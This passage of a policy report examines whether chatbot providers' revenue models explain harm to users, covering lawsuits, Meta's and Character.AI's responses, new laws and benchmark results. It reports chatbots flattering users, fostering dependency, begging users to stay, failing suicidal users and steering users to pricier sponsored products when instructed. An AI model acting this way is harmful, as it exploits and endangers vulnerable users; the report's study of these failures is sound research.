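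The states support these claims by alleging that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. As evidence, they cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models and the way the models mimic human emotion. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, summarizes the accusation as one of recklessly pursuing profit.

Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17. The state alleges that OpenAI put profits ahead of children's safety and that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children emotionally dependent on it (Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026)). The state also alleges that users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and that the service did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI,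 claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

No court has ruled whether these allegations are true. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. In an earlier case, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

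The engagement allegation will be harder to prove than it sounds, because a model can become sycophantic without any engagement data in its training. The states' best evidence would be internal, such as records of the reported test in which OpenAI chose the version of GPT-4o that users came back to most. But the states may not need to prove a motive if they can show that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe and knew that it wasn't.

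This also limits what the suits can achieve. A company can reduce its risk of a deception claim by making its product safer or by promising less. A companion app that openly advertised itself as risky and habit-forming would be harder to sue for deception, though other legal claims might still succeed. The eight states and Oregon are also asking for stronger safeguards, which a change in marketing wouldn't satisfy.

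Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, which is about $475 per resident, or two weeks of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate. If every state won as much per resident, the total would be around $160 billion, enough to threaten the company's survival. But states rarely get everything they ask for, and their settlement with Meta is a more realistic guide to what such cases cost.

### Meta's settlement

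On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta settled child safety claims with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories without admitting wrongdoing. *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (Meta, 2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, while *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion. The difference is probably due to a separate agreement with Texas, which *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) includes in its total of about $18 billion.

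The product changes are unusual because several directly reduce use. By default, users under 18 can spend at most two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and can't use the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the daily limit. Messaging with friends and family is exempt. Meta also mutes most notifications during school hours and prompts teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

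The night block closely resembles the cutoff in the worked example. Meta earns nearly all its money from ads, so the economic argument implies that it would resist this kind of safeguard, and it adopted the block only under heavy legal pressure. The settlement therefore supports the claims that usage-linked revenue makes limits unattractive and that a big enough penalty can overcome this.

The penalty was probably too small to change Meta's priorities more generally. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion legal charge in the third quarter, which helped cut its operating income by 37% to $12.99 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026). But its revenue that quarter was $64.6 billion. The guaranteed part of the settlement, about $12.7 billion, averages $1.27 billion a year, or half a percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter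 rate. The full guaranteed amount is roughly $40 per resident, less than a tenth of what Oregon wants per resident from OpenAI.

Other cases could cost more than the August settlement, which doesn't cover claims by individuals or school districts. EconoTimes reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case.

Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay matching amounts themselves. Bansal and Hendrix add Snap to these competitors and report that Meta would then tighten its own limits too. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) describes the conditional payment as a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and reports finding no precedent for it. TikTok made a similar arrangement with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million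 up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

Meta says teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This argument serves Meta's interests, since it wants its competitors to face the same restrictions, but Ichihashi and Kim's model of competition for attention would also predict this behavior. AI companies could face the same problem, since someone who reaches a limit on one companion app can open another.

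An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the public probably won't see the audit results. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which removes a natural stopping point much as a chatbot's follow-up question does.

### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

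Character.AI stopped offering one form of use. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. By early January 2026, Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families. They did not publish the terms, so other companies can't use the settlement to estimate what a similar case would cost them.

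On October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit as the deadline approached. They could still read old chats, create characters and make videos.

Character.AI had several reasons to act when it did. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban companions for minors. The company also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But according to Deccan Herald, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it would have done so eventually anyway. He also said nobody yet knew whether long, open-ended chats were good or bad for users.

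Lawsuits probably sped up the decision, but their effect can't be separated from that of the new legislation or the bad publicity. The company's revenue model is an unlikely cause because it did not change. Character.AI earned money from ads and a $10 monthly subscription, and was reportedly on track for $50 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

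The ban may also have cost Character.AI fairly little. About 10% of the app's 20 million monthly users said they were under 18. If they brought in as much money per person as adults, they generated $5 million a year. A ten-percentage-point reduction in the yearly risk of a $50 million judgment would be enough to offset that loss. The real loss could have been smaller, because teenagers are less likely to pay, or larger, because an unknown number of them had given a false age. Character.AI did not impose a similar limit on adults, who supplied most of its income.

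SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would make about 10% of users leave, but that many would leave only if every teenager came just to chat. Anand acknowledged that people spent much less time on the other features (techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*), so many of those who stayed presumably used the app less.

It is unclear how well the ban worked, because independent researchers don't appear to have published a test of how many minors still get through. Character.AI introduced software to estimate users' ages, and adults it mistook for minors could prove their age through an outside company, Persona. If, for example, the software caught 90% of two million minors and wrongly flagged 5% of 18 million adults, it would miss 200,000 minors and block 900,000 adults until they proved their age. Some of those adults would leave, so stricter enforcement reduces revenue from adults even when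 the rule covers only children.

Kentucky still sued Character.AI in January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect. On October 12 the company filed for bankruptcy protection. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) puts more weight on the costs. The company was losing money in any case, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that protecting minors ruined it.

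The app is still running while the company looks for a buyer, but it will close if there is no workable offer (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)).

Bankruptcy also limits how well liability deters harm. A company with $30 million left can't lose more than that, so it has no more reason to avoid a $5 billion judgment than a $50 million one. Small companion app companies may therefore take risks that Google or Meta wouldn't. Suing a richer partner, as Garcia did with Google, can help. Google paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal that brought the startup's founders back, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

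### What the new laws target

Lawsuits mostly punish harm after it happens, while laws can require safeguards in advance. Most AI rules so far require warnings or a plan for emergencies but don't restrict how providers earn money.

| Rule | Main target | Effect on revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicide risk, disclosure, minors | Small | In force since January 1, 2026 |
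| New York's companion law | Suicide risk, disclosure | Small | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Dependence and long sessions | Indirect, through reduced use | Apparently in force since July 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbot ads to minors | Direct | Introduced in the US Senate in 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Includes purchases by minors in games | Direct | Proposed in November 2026 |
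| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Information from seven companies | None by itself | Opened in September 2025 |

SB 243 requires companion chatbot providers to have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a mistake that harmed 10,000 users could cost $10 million.

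An early draft of the bill would also have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use the service more. Lawmakers dropped this requirement before passing the bill. The rule on rewards was based on research on slot machines and might have missed companions that are habit-forming because they are predictable. The rule on encouraging use would have mattered more to revenue, since it could have covered manipulative goodbyes and messages that prompt users to return to the app. It would also have been hard to enforce, because better answers also encourage people to return.

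New York also requires AI companion providers to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and to remind users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. Fines can reach $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That would have been 11% of Character.AI's reported annualized revenue, but is about 0.01% of OpenAI's. The reminders also cost providers little, and users can easily ignore them.

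China has come closest to regulating overuse. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft told providers not to design services to addict users or replace human relationships. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and it barred providers from obstructing a user's exit. A chatbot that begged a departing user to stay could break that last rule, whether its provider sold subscriptions or ads. But the draft covered only services offered to the public in mainland China, so it wouldn't protect people elsewhere who use Chinese apps such as Talkie.

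### Rules that act on revenue

Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to Ji and colleagues. It doesn't appear to have passed. The bill would cost OpenAI little at first, because the company already tries not to show ads to anyone it believes is under 18. It would mainly stop OpenAI from reversing that policy, and would put pressure on services that show ads without knowing who is using them. It wouldn't prevent a companion app from selling a teenager a subscription or credits.

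The Digital Fairness Act would restrict purchases. Its ban on loot boxes for minors would remove a source of revenue. Companies could still sell game currencies, but they would have to show prices in real money, which would make the cost easier to see. Neither rule would do much about companion apps if the final text covers only games.

The Federal Trade Commission made the most direct inquiry into revenue in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. The agency can use this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published its findings. The companies' answers could show whether any of them rejected a safeguard after measuring what it would cost. So far, outsiders have had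 to infer this from leaks.

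## Does the revenue model predict how providers behave?

Leaked documents and court papers show how a few companies weighed safety against revenue. Finding out whether revenue models predict behavior more generally requires comparing many companies. Several research groups have scored chatbots from different providers on the same prompts. The scores vary widely, but the differences mostly don't follow the pattern the economic argument predicts.

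### What a fair test needs

A fair test would cover several providers, because one company's conduct may reflect its founder or its lawyers as much as its revenue model. It would measure the same harms in each service, independently of the providers. It would also need to include at least one provider that changed its revenue model while its product, customers and legal position stayed the same. Otherwise researchers can't separate the effect of the revenue model from other differences between, say, Replika and Google.

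No published study appears to do all of this. Benchmarks compare providers but don't track a change in revenue model, and case histories such as the return of GPT-4o follow a single company. The spread of ads in ChatGPT is the best opportunity so far, but research has focused on the ads themselves. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports an SE Ranking survey that found ads in ChatGPT about as often as in Google's AI Mode. Neither project seems to have tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed after the ads arrived.

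Outside evaluators aren't always independent. Mpathic runs a test of how chatbots handle mental health risks, but the leading AI labs also pay it for advice, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

### Deceptive design and companionship

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to this question and one of the oldest. The researchers gave 14 models 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of deceptive design, such as flattery or favoring the developer's own products, and had three AI judges mark the replies. They derived most of the six categories from the incentives of subscription chatbots. Claude models showed deceptive design in 30% to 36% of cases, Gemini models in 48% to 56% and GPT models in 48% to 61%. Meta's Llama 3 70B also reached 61%.

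Meta depends on advertising, so its score fits the economic argument. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the same, and OpenAI had no ads then. Models from the same company also differed a lot. In the category for building a false sense of friendship, Claude 3 Opus scored 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%, although Anthropic sold both the same way. Kran and colleagues write that companies "explicitly designed" some models to favor their own products, but they tested only the replies, which can't show intent.

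HumaneBench, a benchmark from the company Building Humane Technology, tests 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals. Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025) reports that all the models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 had the lowest default scores and GPT-5 had the highest, according to Bellan's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (2025).

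When the researchers told the models to ignore human well-being, 10 of the 15 became harmful, according to ForkLog. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among them, but GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models were not. OpenAI released all four of these GPT models before it sold ads, so advertising can't explain the difference between them.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models on 368 prompts in which users treat the chatbot as a companion. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic in between. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 are both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for free, so the two extremes came from models that earn no direct revenue.

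*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested how 26 models replied to 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, or close rewrites of them. The replies were checked against nine rules, including not flattering users, not claiming human experiences and not using hooks to prolong a conversation. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model tested, even though Musk's companies earned money from subscriptions and from ads on X throughout that period.

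OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-4o had a rate of about 40% across the two published halves of the test, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra, from September. Both newer models came out after OpenAI started selling ads in February, but that doesn't mean the ads helped, and none of the test's nine rules covers commercial steering. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also came first and second on 229 conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private, so the companies can't have achieved these scores just by training on the public questions.

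Researchers don't always agree on what counts as harmful. Kaffee and colleagues treat follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs as a way of retaining users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, treats a decline in follow-up questions as a failing, because such questions can help distressed people work through a problem. A provider that changed how often its chatbot asks follow-up questions could therefore improve on one test and do worse on the other.

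### Crisis response

The most useful comparison for this question covers public apps as well as general chatbots. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI play six suicidal characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second AI flagged harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The last column of this table shows how many conversations contained at least five flags.

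| Provider | Consumer revenue | Deceptive design, Kran and colleagues | Rules broken by newest model, Huang and colleagues | Serious failures in a crisis, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subscriptions | 30–36% | 28.6% | 10.0% |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, ads since 2026 | 48–61% | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Google | Ads in search, subscriptions | 48–56% | About 34% | 35.8% |
| Replika | Subscriptions, in-app purchases | Not tested | Not tested | 76.7% |
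| xAI | Subscriptions, ads on X | Not tested | 13.8% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI | Subscriptions, ads | Not tested | Not tested | 85.0–92.5% |
| Meta | Ads | 61% | Not tested | Not tested |

Grok does best in one column and almost worst in another, partly because Liao and colleagues tested Grok 4.3, an older version that broke about 38% of the rules in *EUDAIMONIA*. But that score was middling, so a model can be reasonably good at avoiding flattery and still handle a crisis badly. An earlier audit of nine models, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), also found the most concerning behavior in a Grok model and the least in a Claude model.

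### Whether the pattern exceeds the noise

Some of the differences in crisis response are far too large to be due to chance. Grok had serious failures in 99 of 120 conversations and Claude in 12. ChatGPT's 20 failures aren't reliably different from Claude's 12, especially since the judge was an OpenAI model.

However, the sample for a question about revenue models is the six products rather than the 960 conversations. Claude and Replika, the two products without ads, rank first and fourth. Four of the 15 possible pairs have an average rank at least that good, so a random pair would do at least as well 27% of the time. Counting Gemini as ad-free, because Google places its ads in search, lowers the figure only to 20%.

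That choice also shows that providers are hard to classify. Meta uses chats to target ads in its other apps, but as of May 2026 its official pages disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI's replies, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The comparisons therefore show that providers differ, but they neither establish that revenue models cause the differences nor rule out a moderate effect.

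### Scoring the four predictions

The benchmarks cover only some of the behavior that the economic argument predicts, so this table also draws on the cases described earlier.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Usage-linked revenue leads providers to tolerate overuse | Meta accepted a night block for teenagers only under legal pressure | Subscription apps also pressure users to stay, and OpenAI had a daily-use target before it had ads | Weak for chatbots |
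| 2. Ad-funded providers suppress what offends advertisers but tolerate commercial steering | Meta focused on scammers who impersonated brands and tolerated many other scam ads | Meta's rules allowed sensual chats with children, and no public audit shows ads changing ChatGPT's answers | First half doubtful, second half untested in chatbots |
| 3. Subscription providers tolerate what paying users demand | Luka and OpenAI restored features that subscribers missed | ChatGPT still restricts erotica and refused undressing prompts that Grok accepted | Fails as a general rule |
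| 4. Providers that sell uncapped purchases tolerate overspending | A small group supplies most of the revenue in online gambling and in the Japanese puzzle game | British gambling companies gave up revenue from heavy spenders, though probably under regulatory pressure | Plausible, but untested for AI |

The first prediction is hard to test on text companions because computing costs so little that subscription providers have nearly the same reason to encourage use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. The logs came from people who reported psychological harm, and romance may be more common among people who already chat a lot. Still, any provider that values frequent use might lose some of it by making its chatbot less romantic.

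There is good evidence that models will steer users toward sponsored products when instructed to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time. But these tests don't show that xAI or OpenAI gives its chatbot such instructions. Users may also be able to avoid the steering easily, since *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

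The Reuters test with photographs counts against the third prediction, since two companies that sell subscriptions, OpenAI and xAI, responded so differently.

### Providers that don't fit

Claude and Replika show the clearest mismatch between revenue model and behavior. Both rely mainly on subscriptions and carry no ads, but Replika had serious failures in the crisis test more than seven times as often as Claude. Google earns far more from ads than either of them, yet Gemini's failure rate was less than half of Replika's.

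The behavior of open-weight models is hard to explain by revenue. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models broke about 60% of the rules in *EUDAIMONIA*, with no clear improvement over time, yet their developers earn nothing when someone downloads a model and chats with it for hours. The developers may have put less work into shaping these behaviors, or copied them from other companies' models.

Published policies don't predict behavior well either. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched four companies' websites in December 2025. They found policies on self-harm and hate speech at DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. Nine months later, xAI's newest model broke far fewer of the rules in *EUDAIMONIA* than DeepSeek's models did.

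### Rival explanations

Legal exposure has the strongest evidence behind it, because companies changed their behavior under legal pressure while their revenue models stayed the same. Meta's settlement and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors are the best examples. But the law can't explain why OpenAI and xAI, both American companies, treated requests to undress people very differently.

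A service's intended audience explains the crisis results better than its revenue model does. Replika and Character.AI sell relationships, and a companion that steps out of its role to recommend a helpline may disappoint the customer. In Liao and colleagues' test, companion apps offered crisis referrals less often than general chatbots did (5.4% against 82.9%). Grok, a general chatbot, was the exception and failed about as often as the companion apps.

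Kran and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on safety explains its low scores. Founders' views might also explain Grok's failures, but Musk ran xAI both when Grok had the worst score in *EUDAIMONIA* and when it had the best. Views are also hard to separate from ownership, because Musk and Zuckerberg control the companies they run. A company's age and size seem to matter less. Google, the oldest and largest of the six companies in the crisis test, came third.

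Competition affects all of these companies, so it better explains the faults they share. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Fortune (2026), these included Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose providers earn money in different ways. Similar training methods could also cause this shared fault.

Technical limits explain some of the rest. Among the Qwen-3 models, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) broke 65.1% of the rules and the version with 32 billion broke 54.9%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to think made no difference. Larger models cost more to run, so if a companion app that earns little per user has to choose a small model, revenue could matter indirectly, through how much money the provider has rather than how it charges.

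### Firms that choose revenue to suit a harm

Even a strong correlation could mislead, because companies choose how they are paid. Suppose ten companies are willing to offer sexual role-play with few limits, and ten are not. Advertisers avoid the first group, so eight of its companies sell subscriptions and two sell ads. In the second group, four sell subscriptions and six sell ads. A researcher would then find lax rules at 8 of 12 subscription companies (67%) but only 2 of 8 ad-funded ones (25%). In this example, the revenue model has no effect on the rules, so forcing a company to switch models would not change its rules.

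Selection can also hide a real effect. If cautious companies tend to avoid ads, ad-free services will look safe partly because of who runs them. If lax companies also avoid ads, because advertisers reject them, the two tendencies may cancel out in an average. Anthropic and Replika could be an example, although two companies are too few to establish the pattern.

Adjusting for company size or audience would help only if researchers could also measure a company's tolerance for harm before it chose its revenue model. Comparing the same service before and after it changes its revenue model avoids most of this problem, unless the company changed its rules and its revenue model for the same reason.

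### A study of ChatGPT's ads

Ads reached ChatGPT users in different countries at different times, and some users in every country never see them. Researchers could use both facts to extend the audit of brand recommendations described earlier. They would send the same questions from new accounts on the Free and Plus plans, before and after ads arrived in a country. If F is the share of replies on the Free plan that recommend brands that advertise, and P the share on Plus, the estimated effect of ads is

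(F after − F before) − (P after − P before).

If the share rose from 20% to 23% on Free and from 20% to 21% on Plus, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Subtracting the change on Plus removes anything that affected both plans equally, such as a brand becoming more popular. If the replies were independent, detecting a two-point effect reliably would take about 13,000 replies in each of the four groups, or 52,000 altogether. SE Ranking collected nearly that many replies in July.

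Plus differs from Free in more than ads, so it would help to add a second comparison group of Free users who accept tighter limits to avoid ads. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to* describes this option. These users pay the same price as Free users who see ads. The researchers would need to keep conversations short and avoid the tools that the ad-free option removes.

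New accounts would also limit the influence of past chats. OpenAI says personalized ads can use those chats, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ads depend only on the current conversation.

The questions should cover more than shopping. Some users would say goodbye, ask for advice about a conflict or describe feeling lonely, and judges would count flattery and attempts to prolong the chat. Researchers could also use the method in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, which compares versions of each scenario that differ in only one thing the teenager does. They should remove the ads from the transcripts before judging, so that the judges can't tell which plan a reply came from.

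The design has two serious weaknesses. Ads have already reached 89 countries, so for most users, researchers can make the "before" measurement only if someone saved suitable replies. And if OpenAI made its main model more commercial everywhere at once, replies would change equally on Free and Plus, and the formula would give zero. To detect this, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT's replies over time with those of other chatbots.

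Researchers could start by sending the same questions every week to several services that don't yet carry ads. If one of these services later changed how it earns money, they would already have data from before the change, which is missing for most of ChatGPT's ad rollout.
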